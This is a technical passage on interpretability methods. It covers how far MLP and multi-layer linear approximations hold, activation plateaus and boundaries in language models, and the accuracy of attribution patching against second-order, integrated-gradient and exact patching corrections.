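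### How to measure the linear range of one MLP

The measurement takes little computation because it only requires running one MLP repeatedly. The following protocol separates the MLP's error from the normalization error and makes results comparable across models.

The measurement starts by recording the residual stream h and the normalized vector x just before the MLP, for several hundred tokens of ordinary text. The first token should be reported separately because its norm is unusually large. The MLP should run in 32-bit precision because the common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each entry by up to 0.4%, which can hide the error of a small step.

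The linear prediction can be computed without building the whole Jacobian. For a plain MLP, the predicted change for a step d in x is W_out (s'(z) ⊗ W_in d), which takes two matrix multiplications. For a gated MLP, the linear part of each hidden unit's change, given earlier, replaces the term in brackets.

**Splitting the error.** Apply each step d to h and let x′ be the new normalized vector. If N is the Jacobian of the normalization and J that of the MLP, the total error is exactly

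[f(x′) − f(x) − J(x′ − x)] + J[(x′ − x) − Nd]

The first bracket is the MLP's own error for the change that reaches it. The second term is the normalization's error multiplied by the MLP's Jacobian. The two can partly cancel, so it is best to report the norm of each as well as the norm of their sum.

**Directions.** Different kinds of direction need separate curves.

| Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|
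| Random vector | Baseline that any model can share |
| Difference between activations on two matched prompts | Error for patches |
| Steering vector | Error for steering |
| Previous layer's contribution | Comparison with Patrawala and colleagues |
| Input weights of one neuron | Close to a worst case for that neuron |
| h itself | Control, since the output should not change |

Measuring error only along random directions would be misleading, because most of a random step goes in directions along which real activations hardly vary. In the Llama layers where the reversal is strongest, Patrawala and colleagues found that 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions account for 80% of the variance in a layer's contributions. On average, a random vector has only 12 to 20% of its squared length in those dimensions. Balogh gives typical condition numbers of 10⁷ to 10⁸ for transformer activations, which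 means they vary millions of times more in some directions than in others.

Doubling the relative step t from 0.01 up to 2.56 gives nine step sizes, or 18 with both signs. Even spacing would put too few points at small steps, where the error is easiest to check against theory. For patches, the step sizes should also include the full distance to the other activation.

The error at each step is best recorded as a fraction of the true change and as a fraction of the predicted change, along with the cosine between the two changes. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026), which measures how a single number computed by the model responds to interventions, divides the error by the predicted change. It finds that the response is approximately linear over a limited range of step sizes and that nonlinear effects grow beyond that range.

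The linear range ends at the first step size where the error exceeds the tolerance, even if the error falls again at larger steps because terms of opposite sign cancel. The error varies across tokens, so its median and 90th percentile are more useful than its mean, which a few tokens with tiny true changes can dominate.

**Checks on the Jacobian and the curvature.** The first check is the halving test from the first section. Once each halving of the step cuts the error to about a quarter, the second-order term gives an independent estimate of the linear range. In the two-neuron example, for d = (1, 0), this term has norm 0.590 and the prediction has norm 1.687, a ratio of 35%. The ratio should reach 10% at 0.286 times the full step, or t = 0.20. The exact functions give t = 0.21 in this direction and t = 0.20 in the opposite one.

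*Transformer Field Theory* also compares the effect of two steps taken together with the sum of their separate effects. This comparison needs no Jacobian and can reveal interactions that single-direction curves miss. When the steps are perpendicular and equally long, the combined step is √2 times as long as either one, so some of the discrepancy may come from its greater length.

The two tests can disagree, as the two-neuron MLP shows for the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1). Together, the steps raise the first pre-activation by 1 and leave the second at 0, and the Jacobian's error is only 2.7% of the true change. But the sum of their separate effects differs from the true combined change by 61%. Each step alone moves the second pre-activation away from 0, in opposite directions, and both moves add a positive error. A researcher who measured only the combined step would find an apparently wide linear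 range that does not hold for either step alone.

Running the same code on the random GELU layer described earlier provides a calibration check before measuring a trained model. For random steps of t = 0.1, the error should be about 7% of the predicted change without normalization and about 8% with RMSNorm before the layer. A trained layer's curve can then be plotted against the random layer's at the same relative steps.

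## Why the error changes shape over many layers

The errors measured so far arise within a single layer, where they usually grow smoothly with the step. A patch made after layer 5 of a 32-layer model passes through 27 more layers before it reaches the output, and each layer receives a step that the earlier ones have already distorted. Over that many layers, the output often hardly changes across a wide range of step sizes and then changes abruptly. A Jacobian taken in the flat range therefore misses most of the effect of a long step.

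### How curvature adds up

Let a layer g feed a later layer f, and treat both for now as functions of one number. By the chain rule, the curvature of the two together is

(f∘g)'' = f''·(g')² + f'·g''

The later layer's curvature is multiplied by the square of the earlier layer's slope, because that slope scales the step the later layer receives, and second-order error grows with the square of the step's length. The earlier layer's curvature is multiplied by the later layer's slope only once, because the later layer scales the earlier layer's error as it would any other small change in its input.

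Because of the residual stream, each transformer layer's slope is 1 plus the slope of what it adds. If L layers all have the same slope s and the same curvature, then for a small step, the relative error after all of them is one layer's relative error multiplied by 1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1).

| Slope of each layer | Factor for 10 layers | Factor for 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 30 |
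| 1.2 | 26 | 1,180 |

With a slope of 0.8, the factor never exceeds 5 because each layer shrinks the step. The table assumes that the errors of all layers have the same sign. If the signs are random, ten layers with slope 1 typically give a factor of about 3 instead of 10. The factors also apply only while the second-order term dominates in every layer.

For vectors, *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives the Hessian of a deep network as a sum over its layers. If we leave out attention and normalization, the Hessian of a readout is

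H = Σᵢ gᵢ s''(zᵢ) bᵢbᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the neurons of all layers after the patch. This has the same form as the single-layer Hessian, but bᵢ is now the gradient of neuron i's pre-activation with respect to the patched activation, and gᵢ is the slope of the readout with respect to the neuron's output. A late neuron can therefore add a large error if the layers before it amplify the step in its direction.

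Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove an upper bound on curvature with the same two terms as the chain rule, using the largest slope and curvature of each function. They apply it layer by layer, including to residual networks, to certify that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) gives a similar bound as a single sum of each layer's curvature times a product of slopes.

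### Ten nearly linear layers

A one-dimensional example shows how mild curvature in each layer can produce an abrupt change overall. Let α be a position on the line between two activations, A at α = 0 and B at α = 1, and let every layer replace α with

α − 0.0318 sin(2πα)

This layer leaves A, B and the midpoint where they are. Its slope is 0.8 at A and B and 1.2 at the midpoint, so it slightly shrinks steps near A and B and slightly stretches steps near the midpoint. Patrawala and colleagues found mostly negative eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B, which indicates that real layers also shrink many steps. An eigenvalue of −0.2, for instance, leaves 80% of the step in the residual stream.

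The table follows several starting positions through one layer and through ten, and compares them with the prediction of the Jacobian at A.

| Start | After 1 layer | After 10 layers | Predicted after 10 | Error, 1 layer | Error, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.170 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 6% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.043 | 16% | 67% |
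| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.054 | 20% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.619 | 0.872 | 0.064 | 22% | 93% |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.107 | 20% | 89% |

For one layer, the error never exceeds about 23% of the true change. After ten layers, the first 40% of the path from A to B moves the output only 13% of the way, and the next 20% moves it another 74%. Interpretability researchers call the stretches where the output changes little plateaus, and the steep zone between them a boundary.

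*Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, a student thesis proposal (Nonaka, 2026), defines the plateau of an activation as the connected region around it where outputs stay within a chosen distance r of the original output, so the plateau's size depends on r. A point can lie on this plateau and still be outside the linear range. At α = 0.2, the output has moved less than 3% of the way to B, but the Jacobian approximation fails to capture 18% of that movement.

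The example also shows how loose the worst-case bounds are. Each layer has a slope of at most 1.2 and a curvature of at most 1.26. For ten layers and a step of 0.1 from A, Entesari and colleagues' bound allows an error of 0.84, while the actual error is 0.0005. The bound uses the steepest slope at every layer, but a point near A never comes close to where the slope is that steep. Entesari and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for changes from one fixed input.

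### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) looked for flat regions in GPT-2 small. They expected to find these regions because of theoretical work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Features in superposition interfere with one another, and toy models suggest that a network has to suppress this interference before it builds up over the layers.

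They took the residual stream before the second layer, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it toward random directions without changing its norm. They then used KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities differed from the original ones. In the example they show, the output barely changed until the rotation reached 40°. Vectors drawn from a normal distribution had no such flat region around them.

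Rotating a vector by an angle θ moves it by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so a 40° rotation is a relative step of t = 0.68. That is a large step, because t = 0.1 already gave an error of 7 to 8% in the random GELU layer.

Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence, which grows with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. The curve would therefore start out flat even if the model were linear. The contrast between real and random starting points is better evidence, since both curves use the same measure. Heimersheim and Mendel warn that the contrast may have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on vectors unlike any it normally produces.

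They also reported that rotating toward another real activation changed the output at a smaller angle than rotating in a random direction. Heimersheim wrote in a later edit that he had become less confident in this result because follow-up work had found baseline effects that could explain much of the difference.

### Boundaries between two activations

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the last token's residual stream activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and measured how far the last layer's output had moved at 50 points along the line.

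In Qwen2-0.5B, the shape of the curve depended on the pair of prompts. The curve had two flat stretches with a sharp jump between them when the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". It was nearly straight for two versions of a sentence about a dusty book, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". In larger Qwen2 models, similar and dissimilar pairs differed less.

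Janiak and colleagues then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was nearly straight in randomly initialized models and became sharper with training and model size. A sharper median could mean that more pairs cross a boundary or that the boundaries are steeper. Two-dimensional slices of activation space in OLMo-7B show the boundaries becoming steeper. In a few slices, some regions also seem to split during training.

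The largest slope of each curve was also measured in Qwen2-0.5B, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1 so that a straight line has slope 1. Pairs whose largest slope stayed below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while those whose largest slope exceeded 10 ended in different tokens.

A boundary involves many neurons. In the same model, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last MLP had opposite signs at the two ends of a path, but the output typically jumped only once. A single neuron crossing the bend in its activation function therefore rarely produces a visible boundary. This is also why plateaus are much larger than the regions where a ReLU network is exactly linear.

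Geometry could produce some of these shapes without any plateau:

- **Cutting across the sphere.** A straight line between two activations passes closer to the origin in the middle, where the direction turns faster. For two perpendicular vectors of equal norm, it turns twice as fast in the middle as at the ends. Normalization alone would then raise the largest slope to about 1.3, far short of 10. The nearly straight curves of untrained models, which also contain normalization, point the same way.
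- **Moving at a constant distance.** Janiak and colleagues measured only the distance from the first prompt's output. An output circling that point at a constant distance would give a flat curve even as it moved a long way, so the flat stretch near the second prompt is weaker evidence than the one near the first.

### The part of the model that builds plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced how a plateau forms in the 36-layer GPT-2 Large. They interpolated along an arc, which avoids the dip in norm, and recorded the activations at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary a little more. With a fixed number of layers between the change and the measurement, early layers sharpened the curve more than late ones, but late layers still had an effect. Similarly, no single step in the ten-layer example creates the boundary.

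Fixing every attention layer's output at its average over the interpolation path changed the curves only slightly. Doing the same to the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. Attention could in principle produce plateaus too, because its softmax saturates when one score is much larger or smaller than the others, but it contributed little in this model.

Normalization isn't necessary either. Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost the same curves in a version of GPT-2 Large that Baroni and colleagues had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. But that model began training with LayerNorm, and its other layers may have taken over part of LayerNorm's function. In the original model, the norm of the residual stream dips near the boundary, so LayerNorm amplifies the step there.

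The MLPs themselves are more sensitive at the boundary. The norm of the MLP's Jacobian peaked at the same place along the path where the activations moved fastest. The peak became narrower in later layers, partly because earlier layers had already pushed most points away from the boundary. This norm combines all input directions, most of which the path doesn't follow, so it only roughly indicates the sensitivity along the path.

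Shinkle and Heimersheim also counted how many neurons changed sign between neighbouring points, per unit of distance the MLP's input moved. This density rose moderately at the boundary. GELU curves most near zero, so having many neurons near zero at the boundary would explain why a Jacobian taken there soon becomes inaccurate.

These experiments used a few prompt pairs, mainly ones chosen because they showed a plateau. The main curves plot the distance to one endpoint's output divided by the sum of the distances to both. This ratio would stay at 0.5 if the output moved away from the midpoint at right angles to the line between the two endpoint outputs, however far it went. The distances between neighbouring points would capture this movement, and they also peaked at the boundary.

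### Larger models with gated MLPs

Two papers from 2026 tested newer models, including several with gated MLPs. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in six models, the largest of which were Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results, without giving details. The later experiments rotated activations toward chosen directions instead of interpolating between prompts, which may explain why the Gemma results differ.

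They rotated activations early in the model and recorded the angle at which the change near the output passed a threshold. This angle depended on the direction. They compared directions that represent a concept, such as wealth or gender, with mixtures of two such directions, and summarized the result in an exponent p. If two concept directions each reach the threshold at the same angle, then for an even mixture the sine of that angle is larger by a factor of

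2^(1/2 − 1/p)

If the model were linear and the two directions had perpendicular effects on the output, p would be 2 and the factor would be 1. The average p was 2.03 for random directions and 2.42 for concept directions. A p of 2.42 gives a factor of 1.06, so the even mixture has to go only about 6% further. Individual directions differ far more. The most responsive had up to 70 times the effect of the least responsive, measured by KL divergence, so a plateau's radius depends on the direction.

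Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the exponent as evidence that models correct errors while preserving features, but they say plateaus could instead reflect general robustness learned in training, or a tendency to return activations to the region where real ones lie. The effect on linear predictions is the same whichever explanation is right.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B around a circle of constant norm and measured how far the output moved per degree. For a very small step, this is the length of the output change the Jacobian predicts, so it measures the slope directly and avoids the problems of relative distance.

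On circles through two real activations, each activation lay in its own slow region, with a fast zone between them. Synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance also lay in slow regions, but the two usually shared one, with no fast zone between them. When a random real pair was compared with a random synthetic pair, the real pair had the higher barrier 94–98% of the time, depending on the model.

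These barriers appeared only across blocks of several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Across a single layer, the speed curves for real and synthetic activations did not differ significantly. Testing one layer at a time could therefore miss the boundaries that matter for a patch. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed all context except the start-of-text marker, which isolates the MLPs but is far from normal use.

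### Predictions from a plateau and from a boundary

In the ten-layer example, the Jacobian at A predicts 11% of the change that a full step to B causes. The Jacobian at the midpoint overestimates the change instead. The slope there is 6.2 after ten layers, so the predicted change for a step to B is 3.1, about six times the true change of 0.5. Even for a step of 0.1 from the midpoint, the predicted change is 0.62 and the true change is 0.37.

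The two errors are connected because the true change is the sum of the slopes along the whole path, so for the same total change, flatter plateaus require a steeper boundary. For example, if the output moves along a straight line with an average slope of 1, and the slope is 0.2 over 80% of the path, it must average 4.2 over the remaining 20%.

A patch usually starts and ends at real activations, which tend to lie on plateaus, so comparing the linear predictions from the two ends may not reveal the error. In the example, the Jacobians at A and B are identical, and the predictions from both miss 89% of the change. Patches between prompts that end in the same token seem safer, since Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves for such pairs in Qwen2-0.5B.

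None of these studies compared a Jacobian's prediction with the true effect of a step across a boundary. The measured slopes imply that the prediction is too small from a plateau and too large from a boundary, but the size of the error in a real model could be quite different from the example.

A low error for small steps doesn't show how far away the boundary is. At A in the example, the curvature is zero, so a second-order estimate predicts no error for any step. The approximation would also pass the halving test, with the error falling by a factor of about 8 or 9 with each halving. Both checks use information from near A, so they could give the same results if the boundary were twice as far away.

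Distances also vary within a model. Finlayson and colleagues mapped Llama's activation space along directions that separate English, Chinese and Greek text. Each language had its own slow region, but the English one covered a much wider range of angles than the other two. A step size measured as safe on English text could easily cross a boundary on Greek text. Researchers therefore need to test a step at its full length, in the direction and on the kind of text where they will use it.

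## When gradient estimates of patching fail, and how to correct them

A researcher who steers a model can choose a smaller coefficient, but a patch has a fixed step d, the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. A component can be an attention head, a neuron or the whole residual stream at one token. Measuring the effect of one patch exactly takes one forward pass, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to *AtP*.

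Attribution patching replaces these runs with the linear prediction g·d, where g is the gradient of a score M, such as a logit difference, with respect to the component's activation. Two forward passes give the activations on both prompts, and one backward pass gives g for every component. The estimate treats everything after the patch as linear, so it includes the linear approximation errors of every later layer.

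### Early tests

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used these estimates to find circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out a task. They estimated the effect of every connection between components and kept the connections with the largest estimates. In two of three tasks, this recovered known circuits better than a much slower method based on exact patching.

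The estimates were inaccurate on a Python docstring completion task, explaining only 27% of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). The model has four attention layers and no MLPs, so none of this error came from an MLP.

The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues interpret as a sign that the estimates are about twice too large. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and at that correlation, a slope of 0.53 means that the estimated and true effects have nearly the same spread, so random scatter alone would produce it. The evidence of overestimation is better for the few connections with the largest estimates. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation for one of these connections from its clean to its corrupted value, the logit difference rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope predicted too large a change.

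The choice of score can also make attribution patching useless. Before any patch, the KL divergence from the unpatched output is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore zero, so the method would predict no effect for any component.

In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, *AtP* traces missed components to two causes, one of which is saturated attention. If a token gives almost all of its attention to one earlier token, small changes in the keys and queries (the vectors that determine attention) barely alter the pattern, and the gradient is close to zero. A large enough patch can still move the attention elsewhere. The proposed fix computes the new attention pattern exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two forward passes.

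The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A linear estimate that makes the indirect effect 10% too strong gives a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To break up such cancellations, *AtP* repeats the backward pass with the gradient through a different layer set to zero each time, then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

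The evidence that cancellation causes these misses is limited. Of the three neurons whose ranking improved most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would imply. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between two indirect paths.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion:

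M(a + d) − M(a) ≈ g·d + ½dᵀHd

Here a is the component's activation and H is the Hessian of M with respect to a, which includes the curvature of all later layers. After the backward pass gives g, differentiating the number g·d with d held fixed gives the Hessian-vector product (HVP) Hd, whose dot product with d is dᵀHd. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching alone.

The remaining error is at most L‖d‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the patch. This can still be large for a long patch, so a multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and computes a new gradient and HVP at the start of each. Each part then has an error of at most L(‖d‖/K)³/6, for a total of at most L‖d‖³/(6K²), so doubling K should cut the error to about a quarter.

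A single GELU neuron that moves from z = −1 to z = 0 follows this rate closely. Its true change in output is 0.159.

| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | −0.083 | 0.242 |
| One second-order step | 0.038 | 0.121 |
| Two steps | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Four steps | 0.152 | 0.006 |

One of the main tests is indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The corrupted prompt swaps the names. Zhang and Wang also tested factual recall, corrupting the prompt by replacing one token with a random one. They patched the outputs of attention heads and measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct next token.

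They compare the correction with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over points on the straight line from a to a + d and multiplies the average by d. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes along this line, so adding up all the changes gives the exact effect of the patch. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness, meaning that the contributions of all inputs sum to the difference between the outputs at the two ends.

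The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The methods in the last two columns each use ten backward passes per head. Zhang and Wang did not run integrated gradients on Llama because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
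|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual recall | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
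| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On IOI, five steps remove over 80% of the error in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, because the patches are so long that the quadratic term overshoots. A third-order expansion also fails in this model. Taking five shorter steps avoids the overshoot, because each gradient and Hessian-vector product has to be accurate over only a fifth of the distance.

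The depth of the patch also matters. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang estimated a median L of 0.065 for heads in the first layer and 0.0001 for heads in the last. A patch in an early layer passes through more nonlinear layers, so its Hessian can change more. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, and L stayed low through most of the network.

### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, despite its name a measure of unreliability, as the size of the second-order correction relative to the linear estimate:

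R = |dᵀHd| / (2|g·d|)

The second-order term barely changes the estimate when R is close to 0, but when R is close to 1, the term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

The score can find heads that attribution patching underestimates, such as L4H11, which detects repeated tokens in GPT-2's IOI circuit. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching gives 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The HVP adds 0.230, so R is 1.32. The corrected estimate of 0.404 ranks the head 12th but is still only about half the true effect.

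The score raises many false alarms. Zhang and Wang tested how well it identified estimates with a relative error above 50% among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of them (recall), but only 36% of the flagged components had such errors (precision). Out of 1,000 components, it would flag 400, about 144 of them correctly, and miss about 18 with large errors. The score worked much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects.

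Computing R already gives dᵀHd, which is all the one-step correction needs, so researchers can apply that correction without extra computation. Flagging components therefore saves time only if researchers then use a slower method on the flagged ones, such as several HVP steps or an exact patch.

To save time on large models, Zhang and Wang describe computing one HVP for all components' steps together and giving each component its share. But component i's share includes the cross terms dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ for every other component j, as well as its own term dᵢᵀHᵢᵢdᵢ. The cross terms describe how patches interact when made together, so they don't belong in an estimate for one patch alone.

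The interaction terms can also be much larger than a component's own term. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured both in Qwen3-8B on IOI. If their signs were random, the interaction terms across all 1,152 heads would typically add up to about 77 times the median head's own term. Isolating each component's own term requires a separate HVP per component.

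The score also uses only the curvature at the starting activation, so it can't detect a distant boundary between two plateaus, such as the one in the ten-layer example from the previous section.

### A neuron's own curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from layers after the patched component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity. For neurons, their evidence is that the curvature of a neuron's activation function has a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the final score with respect to the neuron's pre-activation, as mentioned in the first section. When they corrected the estimates using only the activation function's curvature, the errors were above 750%.

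The chain rule shows why this comparison is misleading. If a neuron's output is a = s(z), then

d²M/dz² = s''(z) · ∂M/∂a + s'(z)² · ∂²M/∂a²

The term with s''(z) comes from the neuron's curvature, and the other comes from later layers. The neuron's curvature is scaled by ∂M/∂a, which measures how strongly its output affects the score. But Zhang and Wang give the local correction as ½s''(z)u² for a shift u in the pre-activation, without this factor, and they don't add it in their appendices.

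For example, consider two GELU neurons at z = 0 in a model whose later layers are perfectly linear. If ∂M/∂a is 0.01 for one neuron and −0.2 for the other, the curvatures of the final score are 0.008 and −0.16. Both curvatures come entirely from the neurons' own activation functions, yet s''(z) is 0.80 for both neurons. A correction without the factor ∂M/∂a would be 100 times too large for the first neuron and have the wrong sign for the second. We would therefore expect a near-zero correlation and very large errors even if all the curvature were local.

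Zhang and Wang's own measurements allow a better test. Setting a neuron's pre-activation to z + u is the same intervention as setting its output to s(z + u), so the true effect is the same. But the linear estimates differ:

patch before the activation: ∂M/∂a · s'(z)u

patch after the activation: ∂M/∂a · (s(z + u) − s(z))

The estimate taken after the activation uses the exact change in the neuron's output, so the neuron's own curvature adds no error. Any remaining error comes from later layers. The table gives the median errors in Pythia-410M.

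| Patched activation | Attribution patching | After one HVP step |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after the activation | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before the activation | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Patching neurons after the activation function instead of before it reduces the error from 35.2% to 4.3%, and from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. So for neurons patched before the activation, most of the error is local, contrary to Zhang and Wang's conclusion. Patching after the activation is also more accurate than the HVP correction, which leaves an error of 11.7% and takes nearly three times as long. *AtP* patches neurons after the activation for this reason.

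The conclusion does hold for attention heads. A head's output enters the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so there is no local curvature, and all of the error comes from later layers.

### Error that smaller steps do not remove

On factual recall, five HVP steps leave an error of 32 to 64%. Integrated gradients does no better, with errors within half a percentage point of these in all three models where Zhang and Wang ran both methods. Nonlinearity alone can't explain errors this large because, as they point out, with enough points integrated gradients for a single head should recover the exact effect that activation patching measures.

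Ten points may not be enough if the path crosses a narrow boundary. In the ten-layer example, the true change from A to B is 1. Dividing the path into equal intervals and averaging the slopes at their midpoints gives the following estimates:

| Number of gradients | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.19 |
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

With few points, the estimate depends heavily on whether one of them falls inside the boundary. If this were the main cause of the errors on factual recall, two methods that sample different numbers of points would be unlikely to agree so closely. More points should also reduce the error, but on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35.

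The close agreement is also surprising because, on a smooth path, ten gradients at midpoints should have about a sixteenth of the error of five second-order steps, which take the same amount of compute. For the GELU neuron above, two second-order steps have an error of 0.027, while four midpoint gradients have an error of 0.0015. Yet Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the two methods on seven of nine tasks. Both methods seem to have converged to nearly the same value, which differs from the measured effect.

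The estimates and the measured effects may therefore describe slightly different interventions. They may patch in opposite directions. Zhang and Wang's introduction describes putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, but their notation starts from the clean activation and moves to the counterfactual one. If the code took gradients in one direction and measured effects in the other, no number of points would make them agree, because the rest of the model would be in a different state. The two calculations could also patch different tokens or average over prompts differently. Zhang and Wang don't give a cause, so these are guesses.

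Rounding is an unlikely cause, since the figures cover the five heads with the largest effects. Errors elsewhere in the paper are also much smaller. Across all heads of Gemma-2-2B, the median error was 7.4% with attribution patching and 0.8% after one HVP step. Those tests also used factual prompts, so the discrepancy must come either from the most important heads or from how the top-five figure was computed.

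Zhang and colleagues later corrected the estimates for 256 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, and integrated gradients behaved as expected. On IOI, integrated gradients left an error of 1.313% with either four or eight points. Exact measurements that took slightly less time than the separate few-patch method left 1.292%. Nearly all of the remaining error therefore came from neurons whose estimates neither method corrected.

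A researcher could look for the cause on factual recall by running integrated gradients on one head and one prompt with 10, 100 and 1,000 points. If the estimate settles on a value other than the measured effect, the two calculations are using different interventions. Until someone does this, the remaining 32 to 64% shouldn't count as linearization error. The figures for attribution patching probably include the same unexplained error. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, five steps removed only 11 of the 51.7 percentage points of error.

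### When to take smaller steps and when to rerun the model

For one patch to one component, rerunning the model is almost always better than correcting the gradient with an HVP. Rerunning takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, while an HVP takes one forward and two backward passes. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches. Much of that gap probably comes from batching, since they ran the patches 16 at a time and the HVPs one at a time.

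They also compared complete methods on all the neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the results for factual recall. The error in the table is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true effects, so it isn't comparable with the top-five errors above.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| One HVP step for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.7 |
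| Five HVP steps for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 points, for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 147 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| 256 exact patches and a shared correction | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Exact patches for all 14,336 neurons | 0% | 53 |

Patching every neuron exactly took less than a third as long as applying five HVP steps to 256 of them. This weakens Zhang and Wang's case for using one HVP step on models with 8 billion or more parameters, where integrated gradients is too slow. Exact patching of Llama's 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, a tenth of the 10,240 backward passes that integrated gradients needs with ten points. Zhang and Wang had to run exact patching anyway to measure the errors of the other methods.

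Zhang and colleagues got the best result for a small budget by using exact patches to correct the estimates for neurons they didn't patch. They patched 64 neurons chosen to represent the whole layer, took the median error of the estimates, and added it to all the remaining estimates. They used the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. This worked because the errors on one prompt often had the same sign. Across three tasks, it reduced the mean error by 17 to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they instead used the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

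Some of this shared error may come from rounding rather than curvature. Every true effect is calculated by subtracting the same clean score, so a rounding error in that score shifts all of them by the same amount. When Zhang and colleagues computed the final scores in 64-bit precision, the improvement in Gemma shrank to 10–23%.

Errors can also recur across prompts. In two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues used exact patches on 50 groups of factual prompts to learn average corrections for 13 to 18% of the heads, and left the other estimates unchanged. This reduced the error in the heads' average effects on new prompts by 75 to 79%. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Where the procedure helped, it would make up for the time it took only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts, so Zhang and colleagues found it better to use that time for exact patches in shorter analyses.

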